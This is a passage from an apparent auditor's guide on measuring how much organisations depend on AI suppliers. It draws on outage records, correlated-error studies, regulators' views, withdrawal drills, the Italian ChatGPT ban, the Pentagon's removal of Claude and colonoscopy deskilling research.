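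The outage was too short to do much harm to a slow function like deciding claims. If the agency had lost its AI for five and a half working hours, 400 competent caseworkers would have fallen about 825 decisions behind, far below the limit of 20,000.

Past outages can also show an auditor where AI is used. The agency's fault reports for that afternoon may show which supposedly separate tools failed together. In financial markets, the Financial Stability Board cites a working paper by Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2024), which found that ChatGPT outages were associated with changes in trading volume and price variation. This suggests, without relying on a survey, that some investors were using ChatGPT to trade.

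### Different models can make the same mistakes

Two suppliers that share no infrastructure may still fail together by giving the same wrong answer. This is called correlated error, and it matters most when one AI checks another. Suppose the agency's AI gets 500 of its 10,000 weekly drafts wrong, and a second AI with the same error rate checks them. If their mistakes were independent, the second AI would miss roughly 25 of the bad drafts each week. If it made the same mistakes as the first AI on half of the bad drafts, it would miss 250.

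*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) measured correlated error with multiple-choice legal questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but someone who didn't already know the answer couldn't tell which model was right.

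The vote did badly partly because it included models weaker than the best one, but this can't be the main reason. If 15 models were each right 80% of the time and made their mistakes independently, the majority would be right more than 99% of the time. The 87% figure needs more caution, because a multiple-choice question offers only a few wrong answers and one of them is often more plausible than the rest. Models might agree less often when they write their own reasons for refusing a claim. But if the only choice is to pay or refuse, two models that are both wrong about a claim must agree.

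Forecasting gives similar results. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means errors that move exactly together. It cites a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because the human figures come from another study and a surprising event can make every forecaster wrong in the same direction. GPT-4o is now an old model, but newer models aren't necessarily more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were substantially more correlated among accurate models, and among models that shared a developer or base architecture.

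An agency that wants a second AI as a check should therefore prefer one from a different developer, but shouldn't assume that this is enough. It can run both on old claims whose correct outcomes it knows and count the mistakes they share. Even if they share many, the second supplier could still be valuable during an outage.

### What financial authorities have said about concentration

Financial authorities have studied shared AI suppliers in some detail, but they still know little about what firms would lose without them. The Bank of England and FCA's 2024 survey found that outside suppliers had implemented 33% of AI uses in British finance, up from 17% in 2022. When firms named their model providers, the top three accounted for 44% of mentions, up from 18%. The top three cloud providers accounted for about three-quarters of mentions in their category. These shares are based on how often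 firms named each supplier, so they don't measure how much work each one supports.

The Bank of England's April 2025 *Financial Stability in Focus* listed operational risks from AI providers, including reliance on a small number of them, among its main concerns. In October the Financial Stability Board reported that financial firms seemed to make only limited use of generative AI in critical operations so far. But fewer than half of the authorities it surveyed collected data on AI every year, and none did so more often. The Board also found little evidence that authorities were examining in depth whether firms could replace one AI service with another.

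In October 2025, members of the Bank of England's AI consortium discussed concentration among outside providers and disruption from model updates, according to that month's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes*. In February 2026, members said that shared dependencies could make firms fail together even when their models differed. These were the members' own views and did not commit the Bank.

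The UK House of Commons Treasury Committee accused the Bank of England of a "wait and see" approach. It called on the Treasury to designate major AI and cloud companies as critical third parties by the end of 2026, which would bring their services to financial firms under the regulators' oversight. Breeden (2026), the Bank's deputy governor, rejected the accusation in April 2026 in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*. She wrote that financial firms did not appear to be using advanced AI in ways that threatened the whole system, but that the risk could grow rapidly. She also confirmed that the Treasury had not yet designated any companies. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reported that a Treasury minister had told the committee the government expected to make its first decisions that year.

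The Bank of England sounded more worried by July, when its *Financial Stability Report* (2026) concluded that rapid progress in AI had significantly increased cyber and operational risks. The report also stressed the importance of putting the critical third party regime into operation. Designating suppliers under the regime would help regulators examine companies that a single bank has little power to inspect, but banks would still need to find out for themselves whether they could switch suppliers.

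## Testing what happens when the AI is taken away

Once an auditor knows which AI systems a function uses and who supplies them, she can test how the function copes without them. Tests range from asking managers to imagine an outage to switching the AI off for weeks while real claimants wait. More realistic tests cost more and can do more harm, so it makes sense to start with the cheaper ones and fix the problems they expose. For example, the auditor should find out whether the invented claims agency has blank forms before she stops its AI for a week.

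In every test, the auditor measures how much work people finish, how many mistakes they make, how long claimants wait, and how long the function takes to return to normal.

### Tabletop exercises

In a tabletop exercise, the people who would handle an outage talk through an imaginary one. At the agency, the auditor might gather the operations manager, two caseworkers, a clerk from the post room and somebody from the vendor. She tells them that the AI stopped at nine on Monday morning and asks who decides when to start working by hand. Half an hour later, she says that it is now Thursday and the vendor still can't say when the AI will return.

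The exercise takes an afternoon and harms no one. It produces no decisions, so the auditor has to rely on people's estimates of their output, errors and delays. But she can also watch them plan, and may find that their plans conflict. The operations manager might intend to borrow 50 clerks from the appeals office to sort incoming claims, while the head of appeals expects to need all of them because hurried decisions will lead to more appeals.

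A tabletop exercise tends to make an organisation look too capable, because any plan people propose is assumed to work. If the operations manager says that 400 caseworkers will decide 10 claims each that week, the exercise counts 4,000 claims as decided, whether or not the real caseworkers could do it. Estimates of recovery time are probably even less accurate, since few participants will have cleared such a large backlog.

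### Announced drills

In an announced drill, the agency tells its staff the date, switches the AI off and has them decide real claims by hand. This lets the auditor count decisions rather than estimate them. To measure errors, she asks experienced caseworkers to decide a sample of the same claims again without seeing the first decision. She needs a similar sample from an ordinary week, because caseworkers who sign AI drafts also make mistakes, and only the difference between the two error rates counts as a loss. She records claims that nobody opened as delays. After the AI is switched back on, she keeps counting until the queue returns to its old length.

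Many hospitals offer a useful precedent because they rehearse for "downtime", when electronic patient records are unavailable. Staff write orders and notes on paper, look up recent results in a backup copy and carry requests to the laboratory by hand. Once the system returns, somebody has to type in the paper notes, and until then the record may not show a drug that a nurse gave during the outage. A drill that ended as soon as the system returned would miss this danger. Hospitals also tend to schedule planned maintenance for quiet hours, which protects patients but makes the experience a poor guide to losing the system at a busy time.

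Losing electronic records is a weaker precedent for losing an AI that makes judgements. A doctor without the electronic record can write on paper roughly what she would have typed, and a young nurse may be slow with unfamiliar forms but still knows how to look after the patient. If an AI has been choosing which evidence matters in a benefit claim, paper forms won't help a caseworker who has never had to make that choice.

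Advance notice also distorts the result. Before the drill, caseworkers can reread the rules, finish their difficult claims and save some easy ones, and managers can cancel leave. This raises output for a few days, and people may work at a pace they couldn't keep up for a month. But a short drill can also make people look worse than they are, because they spend the first day looking for forms and trying to remember procedures that would be familiar by the third week. The auditor can't assume these distortions cancel out, but if she reports each day separately, readers can at least see whether output was rising or falling when the drill ended.

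### Unannounced drills

An unannounced test keeps staff from preparing, because only the few senior people who agreed on the date know that the AI will be stopped. The auditor can then record how long it takes before anyone reports the failure and before anyone decides to work by hand, delays that an announced drill hides. She can also see what happens to claims that the AI had half finished.

But caseworkers who believe the outage is a normal one may reasonably wait for it to end, so low output on the first day may reflect what they expected rather than what they could do. Others may use a chatbot on their phones, in which case their output will overstate what they can do unaided. The auditor should ask people afterwards what they used and promise that nobody will be punished for their answer.

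An unannounced drill also puts claimants at risk without warning them. The agency should decide beforehand what would end the drill, such as an urgent claim from someone without food waiting more than a day. For ambulance dispatch, an acceptable drill with real callers is hard to imagine. It would be better for the auditor to have off-duty dispatchers handle recorded calls, even though they would know that no one was in danger.

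### Randomised switch-offs

A drill compares a week without AI with other weeks, when claims may have been easier or fewer staff absent. In a randomised switch-off, the agency avoids this problem by comparing caseworkers with and without AI over the same period. It might choose 40 of its 400 caseworkers by lot, turn off their AI for four weeks, and assign incoming claims at random among all 400. It chooses by lot because volunteers would probably be the people most confident of coping without AI.

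If the 40 are competent, they decide 400 claims a week instead of 1,000. The backlog grows by 600 a week, or 2,400 over the four weeks, well within the agency's limit of 20,000. The auditor compares the two groups' output, errors and delays week by week, then measures how quickly the 40 return to 25 claims each per week once they have the AI back.

She can also calculate how precise her estimate is. Suppose the standard deviation of caseworkers' unaided output is 4 claims a week. The standard error of an average over 40 people is then 4 ÷ √40, or about 0.6. If the 40 average 10 claims, the 95% confidence interval for the average caseworker runs from about 8.8 to 11.2, or roughly 3,500 to 4,500 claims a week for the whole agency.

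If the test takes the AI away from 40 of an agency's 400 staff, a full outage may cause far more than ten times their losses. During the test, the 40 can ask for help from 360 colleagues who still have the AI, and the AI still sorts the incoming claims. Supervisors also have time to answer questions from 40 people, but perhaps not from 400. Switching off the AI in whole offices would reduce the help from colleagues, but it would leave the auditor with fewer units to compare, and one badly run office could change the result.

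### How long the claims agency could last

The auditor can now compare the results with the impact tolerance. If the tests confirm that all 400 caseworkers are competent, the backlog grows by 6,000 claims a week without the AI and reaches the limit in about 3.3 weeks (20,000 ÷ 6,000).

Suppose the agency also has a contract with a second AI supplier, whose model takes two weeks to connect and then brings total output up to 7,000 a week. The backlog is 12,000 when the model is connected. It then grows by 3,000 a week and reaches the agency's limit of 20,000 after another 2.7 weeks, or 4.7 weeks in total. If the second model could restore the full 10,000 a week, the backlog would stay at 12,000.

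| End of week | Backlog with no AI | Backlog if a second supplier restores 7,000 a week after two weeks | Backlog if it restores 10,000 a week after two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,000 | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| 2 | 12,000 | 12,000 | 12,000 |
| 3 | 18,000 | 15,000 | 12,000 |
| 4 | 24,000 | 18,000 | 12,000 |
| 5 | 30,000 | 21,000 | 12,000 |

An auditor can use the same method for other functions. If A claims arrive each week, people decide U a week unaided, and a second supplier raises total output to V after s weeks, the backlog reaches a limit of L after

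T = s + (L − s(A − U)) ÷ (A − V) weeks.

This holds as long as the backlog is still below L when the second supplier starts and V is less than A. If the second model were connected after one week instead of two, the agency would last 5.7 weeks, a week longer, because the backlog grows twice as fast before the model is connected as it does afterward.

These figures separate the agency's supplier dependence from its category dependence. If it lost its present supplier, it would make 6,000 fewer decisions a week for two weeks and 3,000 fewer a week after that. If it lost all AI, it would make 6,000 fewer a week throughout. Before a drill starts, the auditor has to decide whether staff may switch to another AI, because that determines whether the drill tests the agency's dependence on its supplier or its staff's ability to work without AI.

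The calculation also assumes that caseworkers reach full speed on the first day. Frimpong (2026) argues in *AI Debris* that removing an AI rarely restores the earlier organisation, because skilled people may have left and the remaining staff may keep to routines designed around the AI. The paper is conceptual and doesn't measure how long recovery takes, but the agency can allow for a slower start. If its caseworkers made 2,000 decisions in the first week, 3,000 in the second and 4,000 a week from then on, the backlog would reach 20,000 after 2.8 weeks instead of 3.3.

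Frimpong also warns that an AI's classifications can stay in an organisation's records after the AI is removed. During a drill, a caseworker may be reading the AI's summary of a claimant's previous claim, so she still has some help from the AI.

### Italy's ban on ChatGPT in 2023

Governments sometimes take an AI away, which lets researchers study a withdrawal they could hardly have arranged themselves. On 1 April 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns. It lifted the block in late April, after OpenAI responded.

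Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, studied how the ban affected programmers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code that records the time of every change. Their data covered over 36,000 users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain for four working days before the ban and four after it. They subtracted the change in activity in the other three countries from the change in Italy, a method called difference-in-differences. Anything that affected all four countries equally, such as the approach of Easter, cancels out. The method fails if Italians would have behaved differently from the others that week anyway, so they repeated the analysis for two earlier periods without a ban and found no similar effects.

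Across all the Italian users, output didn't change significantly. But it rose among those who had opened their accounts in 2017 or later, whom Kreitmeir and Raschky treat as less experienced. These users normally did productive work on the site on about 23% of days, and the ban raised this by about two percentage points. Project owners also accepted a larger share of these users' proposed changes. Users with older accounts did about as much work overall but less of one routine task, closing "issues" (the bug reports and requests attached to a project). They normally closed an issue on about 2% of days, and the ban cut this by about 0.8 percentage points, although the statistical evidence for the fall was weak.

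Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that beginners did better without ChatGPT because it had given them faulty code and they were slow to notice the errors, though they admit that it may simply have distracted them. The version of ChatGPT that Italians lost in 2023 was much worse at programming than current models, so beginners who lost AI today might not benefit.

*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025), a later study of the same ban, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the four-week ban until four weeks after it. The study found that losing ChatGPT reduced productivity, measured by new projects, saved code and proposed changes, by 6.4%. Less experienced developers had benefited most from having ChatGPT. The Italians' use of programming languages that were new to them fell by 8.4%. Bonabi and colleagues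 interpret this as slower learning, although people can try a language without mastering it.

The two studies used different comparison countries and measured output differently, which may explain part of the disagreement. Bonabi and colleagues put more weight on the difference in length, because software projects go through cycles of design, writing and testing that four days can't capture. If they are right, an auditor who ended a drill on the fourth day could have concluded that beginners were better off without AI, when over a month they were worse off. For a function like deciding claims, which has a tolerance of several weeks, the longer study is the better model. Its weakness is that other differences between the countries have more time to affect the result.

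Neither study measured category dependence. Programmers in Italy could still use GitHub Copilot, an AI that completes code. Kreitmeir and Raschky also found a sudden jump in Google searches for virtual private networks, which can get around a national ban by hiding a user's location. ChatGPT had been available for only four months, so few people could have lost much skill by using it.

### Four days without language models

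By 2026, people had used language models long enough to find their absence much more disruptive. In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked frequent users in South Korea to work without them for four consecutive days. They recruited eleven people and excluded one who didn't follow the rules. Six of the remaining ten were students, and the others were a DJ, a content creator, a junior software developer and a private English teacher. Participants wrote a diary entry when they felt the urge to use a model, with a minimum of five entries a day, and produced 200 in total. The researchers also interviewed each participant for about an hour.

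The participants found web searches laborious and often underestimated how long a task would take. The English teacher rearranged her schedule or worked overtime. Some accepted lower quality, like the graduate student who decided her English messages to her professor didn't have to be perfect. Several were reluctant to ask other people for help because they expected to be a burden, although some who did ask found people more helpful than the models. But participants also said they understood their work more clearly when they had to reason it out themselves, and that the results felt more like their own.

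The study didn't measure output or errors, and Oh and colleagues chose people who scored highly on a scale of dependence, so it can't show how much a typical worker would lose. But it shows how people can get through a short, announced drill without doing the work. One participant admitted that she had been putting things off and would start on them now that the study was over. Another said that she wouldn't have taken part if she'd had a coding assignment that week, because she had never done one without ChatGPT.

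Caseworkers could distort the results of a drill by deciding the easiest claims and postponing the rest until the AI returns. Suppose each of them decides 10 claims a day this way during a two-day drill. The auditor would report that each could decide 50 a week by hand, when the true figure is 10. To prevent this, she should assign claims at random, list the ones that people postponed, and check how output changes in the days after the AI returns.

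### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic's customers lost access to a leading model, Claude Fable 5, with almost no warning. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government had cited national security and ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. The company switched both models off for everyone. It said the government's letter gave no details, but it understood that the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic considered the method minor and said other public models could find the same software flaws.

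According to Harris and Cho in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, the government lifted the controls on 30 June. The controls had lasted 19 days, counting both the first and the last.

This test was realistic in that nobody could prepare for it, but it was mild in most other respects. Anthropic named no replacement for Fable 5, but it said that all its other models would stay available, and the law firm Greenberg Traurig noted that these included Claude Opus 4.8. Customers could switch to another Anthropic model without negotiating a new contract. Rival companies' models were also still available. Most customers could probably keep using AI, with some loss of quality and some time spent testing the replacement.

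The claims agency would have coped easily with the suspension. If an older model had restored 9,000 decisions a week from the next day, the backlog after 19 days would have been about 2,700. Even with no AI, 400 competent caseworkers would have kept the backlog to about 16,300, below the limit of 20,000. But the suspension tested dependence on only one model, for less than three weeks. An organisation that coped well may still be unable to manage without its supplier, let alone without AI.

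An auditor could still have learned something from the outage if she had collected the records quickly. They might have shown which tools stopped, how long staff took to notice, who chose the replacement, and whether anybody checked its work before relying on it.

### The Pentagon's removal of Claude

The US military's removal of Claude took much longer. Early in 2026, Anthropic was the only AI company with models on the Pentagon's classified systems, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. A source told CBS News that Claude mainly searched large numbers of intelligence reports for patterns. The Pentagon wanted to use it for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. After talks failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on 27 February that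 he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and phase out its products within six months. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the military used Claude in the war.

In a memo dated 6 March, Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, gave commanders 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from their systems, including those for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare. Contractors had the same deadline to stop using them on Pentagon work. Only Davies could grant exemptions, and only for "mission-critical activities" that directly supported national security operations and had no viable alternative. Applicants also had to submit a plan for reducing the risk. An auditor would learn a lot from the applications, because each applicant had to argue that nothing else could do what Claude did.

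According to Military Times, the Pentagon also ordered its contractors to assess and report how much they relied on Anthropic. Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic* reports that an investor told CNBC ten of his firm's defence start-ups were already replacing Claude with another service.

Replacing it on military networks was harder. *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports the Pentagon's chief AI officer saying on 17 March that it would take more than a month just to start moving operations in Iran to another system. One difficulty was Maven, the software company Palantir's platform for analysing intelligence and choosing targets. Military Times reported that Palantir had built many of Maven's instructions and automated sequences of tasks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming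 tool, and would have to rebuild parts of the software. The head of another contractor estimated that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months.

An official told Military Times that some staff had gone back to using Microsoft Excel to do some tasks by hand that Claude had done before, such as searching large data sets. This is the clearest reported case in the episode of people doing without AI. A Pentagon technologist said that other staff were "slow-rolling" the change because they were still using Claude to automate their work. One federal agency's chief information officer planned to move slowly in the hope that the government and Anthropic would settle before the deadline.

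People who expect an AI to return have little reason to practise working without it, and the legal position gave them reason to wait. MeriTalk reported that a judge in California sided with Anthropic on 27 August over the wider federal restrictions, while an appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's designation two to one on 25 September. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and its request was still pending on 10 November (Foretek, 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*).

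Claude was still in use when Hegseth's six months ran out in late August and when the memo's 180 days ended on 2 September. On 10 September Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes him as saying that all the work on Maven had moved "months ago". On 5 October the Pentagon told the BBC that it "has ceased the use of Anthropic products", and it gave MeriTalk the same statement. The removal had taken more than seven months.

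Several people familiar with the matter described a less orderly ending to the BBC, whose report MyJoyOnline reprinted. They said that the Pentagon had still been using Claude the week before, for research, intelligence and operations against Iran, and that Claude had been embedded in Maven. The BBC didn't say outright that Maven was still running Claude that week, so both accounts could be true if the remaining use was elsewhere. But if the sources meant that Maven still used it, they contradict Michael. He was defending the policy, so he had a reason to make the change sound easy. The sources were mostly anonymous, and they included former officials and contractors who may not have known about every recent change. Neither side gave figures that an outsider could check, and Michael's 90% is hard to interpret without knowing whether he was counting systems, users or tasks.

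If Maven did move months before September, Palantir replaced Claude much faster than the 12 to 18 months the contractor estimated. Even so, the military was fortunate that it could keep using Claude in the meantime. Fable 5's customers had no such grace period. An organisation that needs months to change models and gets a few hours' notice could be without AI for most of those months.

The Pentagon did become less dependent on a single supplier. By 1 May it had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other technology companies on classified systems, according to Harris and Cho. Michael said relying on only one model had been a mistake, whatever the merits of the dispute with Anthropic. He also said soldiers using Maven preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's model, Grok, much faster than either. The military should now find it easier to carry on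 if one of these companies fails or refuses a contract.

The change left category dependence almost entirely untested, because rival models took over most of Claude's work. There is reason to suspect it is high. Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral, told CBS News that the military was processing about a thousand potential targets a day, and that AI was doing work that used to take days of analysis. To measure this dependence, the Pentagon would have to give analysts a day's intelligence reports without any AI, then record how many they got through and what they missed. The staff who went back to Excel did something similar by accident, but Military Times gave no figures for how much slower they were or how many mistakes they made.

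## Designing a test of unaided human skill

A withdrawal test shows how much work people can do without AI today, but not whether AI has made them worse at it. Suppose caseworkers at the invented claims agency average 7 claims a week in a drill, when a competent caseworker decides 10. They may have lost skill or never had it, or the rules may have become more complicated since the rate of 10 was measured. Each cause needs a different remedy, and if AI use is eroding the skill, the caseworkers will be even less able to work without it next year.

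### What to measure

To find out whether using AI erodes a skill, the auditor tests people before they start using it and again after a period of use, along with similar people who don't use it during that period. Everyone takes the tests without AI, whereas in a randomised switch-off most caseworkers keep it. Testing the same people both times prevents the auditor from mistaking staff turnover for a change in skill, and the comparison group shows how their skill would have changed without AI use.

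The tasks should be equally hard each time but not identical, because people remember cases. The auditor can prepare two sets of old claims whose correct outcomes she knows, give half the caseworkers the first set and half the second, and swap the sets for the later test. Whoever marks the answers shouldn't know which group a caseworker belongs to. The auditor has to record both speed and errors, since a caseworker can improve one at the expense of the other.

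She then compares the change among AI users with the change among the others, using the same difference-in-differences method as the studies of Italy's ChatGPT ban:

Effect of AI use = (A₂ − A₁) − (C₂ − C₁)

A is the average unaided score of the people who use AI, C is the average of those who don't, and 1 and 2 stand for the tests before and after.

Suppose the agency had introduced its AI in one office a year before the others, and had tested everyone at the start and end of that year. Caseworkers in the AI office went from deciding 10 claims a week unaided to 7. Caseworkers elsewhere went from 10 to 9, because a new rule made claims slower to decide. The effect of AI use is (7 − 10) − (9 − 10) = −2 claims a week. If the agency had looked only at the AI office, it would have wrongly attributed the whole drop of 3 claims to the AI.

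As in the Italian studies, the result would be misleading if the two groups would have changed differently even without the AI, for example because the new rule mostly affected the kind of claim the first office handles. Testing both groups several times before the AI arrives lets the auditor see whether their results were already diverging.

The agency can't run this test now, because all 400 caseworkers already use the AI. It can still measure what they can do unaided today, which it needs to know to plan its fallback. To find out whether lack of practice is hurting their skills, it could randomly choose some caseworkers to decide a few claims by hand every week, then test everyone without AI after six months.

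### Four designs

| Design | Cost | What it can prove | What else could explain the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before and after: test people before the AI arrives and again later | Low, especially if good records exist | That unaided performance changed | Anything else that changed in the meantime |
| Staggered introduction: offices get the AI on different dates | Moderate, because some offices have to wait | That the AI caused the change, if a lottery sets the dates | Chance differences between a few offices |
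| Randomised access: a lottery decides which individuals use the AI | High, because some people work more slowly for months | That the AI caused the change, with the least room for doubt | People without the AI may borrow it from colleagues |
| Long-term cohort: follow users and non-users for years | High, and results come late | How skills develop over a career, including newcomers' | Users may differ from non-users, and people may leave |

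Randomly assigning who gets the AI is the most convincing design, but few managers will deny people a useful tool for long enough to see a slow decline in skill. Introducing the AI to one office after another, in random order, is often a good compromise, because a large organisation can rarely install a new system everywhere at once anyway. The comparison ends when the last office gets the AI, so it can't detect a loss that takes longer to appear.

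The Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals for US military veterans, used a lottery when it introduced AI for colonoscopies. In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the large bowel with a camera and removes growths called polyps. The AI marks possible polyps on the screen. The usual measure of the doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the percentage of examinations that find at least one adenoma, a type of polyp that can become cancerous. *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026) reports that the rate rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at 42 facilities with the AI and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at 97 without it, a difference in differences of 4.9 percentage points.

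This measures how much the AI helped while it was available. To measure unaided skill, the hospitals would also have had to switch it off during some randomly chosen weeks. Dominitz and colleagues say that its effect on skill remains undetermined. That test may no longer be possible. *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*, in GI & Hepatology News, reports that the Veterans Health Administration used the results to decide to buy the devices for all its facilities, which leaves no comparison group. An auditor who hears of such a purchase should test people before the equipment arrives.

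### The Polish colonoscopy study

The best-known evidence that AI can harm unaided performance is a before-and-after comparison at four Polish centres that introduced a polyp-detecting AI in late 2021 (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*). Once introduced, the AI switched on automatically on some days and off on others. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In roughly the three months before the AI arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). In the three months afterwards, on days without the AI, they did so in 145 of 648 (22.4%), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

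The study's great strength is that it used real patients and a measure that predicts who later gets cancer. But nobody knows how many of these patients had adenomas, whereas an auditor who tests caseworkers on old claims knows the right answers. A lower detection rate could therefore mean that doctors missed more adenomas or that fewer patients had any.

The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used the AI, but the days with the AI switched on provide a partial check. On those days the doctors found adenomas in 186 of 734 examinations, or 25.3%, down from 28.4% before they ever used the AI. Budzyń and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which the same device raised detection by about a fifth, which would have brought the rate to about 34%. This suggests that something lowered detection whether or not the AI was on, perhaps a change in the patients. The AI may still have done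 harm, because it can only mark a polyp if the doctor points the camera at it, so doctors who search less thoroughly will do worse with or without the AI.

### Rival explanations for the fall

Patients in the second period were somewhat younger (median age 59, against 62), and more of them were men (45.4%, against 38.0%). Adenomas are more common in men and in older people, so the age difference would lower the detection rate and the sex difference would raise it. After Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for sex, age group and alarming symptoms, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower in the second period. But they divided age only into under 60 and over, and they didn't know why more than a third of the patients had been referred. Poland had also suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. Zhou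 (2025), a Stanford gastroenterologist who reviewed the study in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, concludes that some differences between the patients probably remain.

Workload may have mattered too. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, and Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, suggests that doctors may have been more tired or had less time. The increase may overstate the extra work, because the study didn't count screening examinations, which the doctors were no longer doing. The study also had no data on withdrawal time, the time a doctor spends inspecting the bowel while pulling the camera out, which would have shown whether they were hurrying. Zhou considers this an important gap.

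Doctors who can choose when to use an AI may save it for certain patients, so the patients they examine without it would not be typical. The automatic switching made such choices difficult in Poland. However, Zhou points out that the paper does not make clear whether every patient in the later unaided group was assigned at random, and staff who knew the schedule could have booked some patients for particular days.

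Lower effort is the explanation that matters most to an auditor, because it would be a real effect of the AI but not a loss of skill. The doctors could see whether the AI was on, and after getting used to its help they may have looked less carefully without it. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who use such tools become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when working alone. They also argue that the fall was not due to the passage of time, because doctors this experienced are unlikely to change much in skill over a few months. For the same reason, it is hard to believe that these doctors forgot how to recognise an adenoma in three months, but their habits of attention could plausibly have changed that fast.

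The fall was also much larger at the two centres that started with the highest rates (12.1 and 8.4 points) than at the other two (about 4 points and 1 point). A centre with an unusually good autumn would probably have got worse anyway, and the paper acknowledges that this may explain part of the large falls.

### The authors' reply and the later studies

van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter published under the same title as the study, offered another interpretation. If an AI reliably spots polyps, doctors may practise spotting them less and put more attention into exposing hidden parts of the bowel or judging which growths matter. They call this skill reallocation and consider it unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills they would need without the AI. They recommend that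 hospitals audit performance with and without AI separately and schedule regular practice with it off.

In their published reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori described the study as hypothesis-generating rather than definitive. They called for carefully controlled trials that also account for changes in skill over time. Mori also co-authored a Norwegian trial, published in June 2026, that found no deskilling.

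*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after their use of AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before the AI was introduced and 27.2% after it was removed. The rate for the seven less experienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but this gain almost disappeared once the analysis adjusted for which doctors did the examinations, because several with lower rates did very few in the last phase.

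The Norwegian result is weaker evidence against deskilling than it first appears. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, almost as large as the Polish one. The less experienced doctors averaged 17 more months of experience in the last phase than in the first, which could have hidden a loss of skill. The trial also excluded polyps smaller than 5 mm, which may be the first that an inattentive doctor misses. The situations differed too, because the Polish doctors were still using the AI on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the harm may disappear some time after the AI is removed.

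*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) studied a Japanese centre that installed AI in half of its examination rooms. Over three years, detection in the rooms without AI did not decline, and doctors who were already good at finding adenomas at the start got better. But the doctors worked in both kinds of room, so there was again no group that never used the AI, and the doctors who improved might have improved just as much without it. An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the findings reassuring but notes that the research team included developers of the AI.

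The Polish study is therefore a good reason to test for deskilling, but it can't reliably show how much skill people lose. The results of all three studies could be correct if doctors pay less attention when they first start alternating between working with and without AI, and later recover.

### How many cases a test needs

A test with too few cases will often miss a real decline. If the detection rate falls from p₁ to p₂, the number of examinations needed in each period is roughly

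n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real, which statisticians call 80% power. For a fall from 28% to 22%, the test needs 7.84 × (0.2016 + 0.1716) ÷ 0.0036, or about 810 examinations in each period. The Polish study had 795 and 648 examinations, which gave it about 75% power. Detecting a fall half as large, from 28% to 25%, would take about 3,400 examinations in each period.

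Adding a comparison group means the test needs more examinations, because the auditor has to estimate two changes and subtract one from the other. If the comparison group stays at 28%, she needs about 1,700 examinations in each group in each period, or 6,800 in total instead of 1,620. This may explain why so many researchers settle for a before-and-after study.

Sample-size calculations are worth checking even in published trials. Pedersen and colleagues planned to detect a rise from 30% to 35% and stated that this required 688 examinations per phase in each experience group. The formula gives about 1,370, twice as many. Their less experienced doctors performed only 476 in the last phase.

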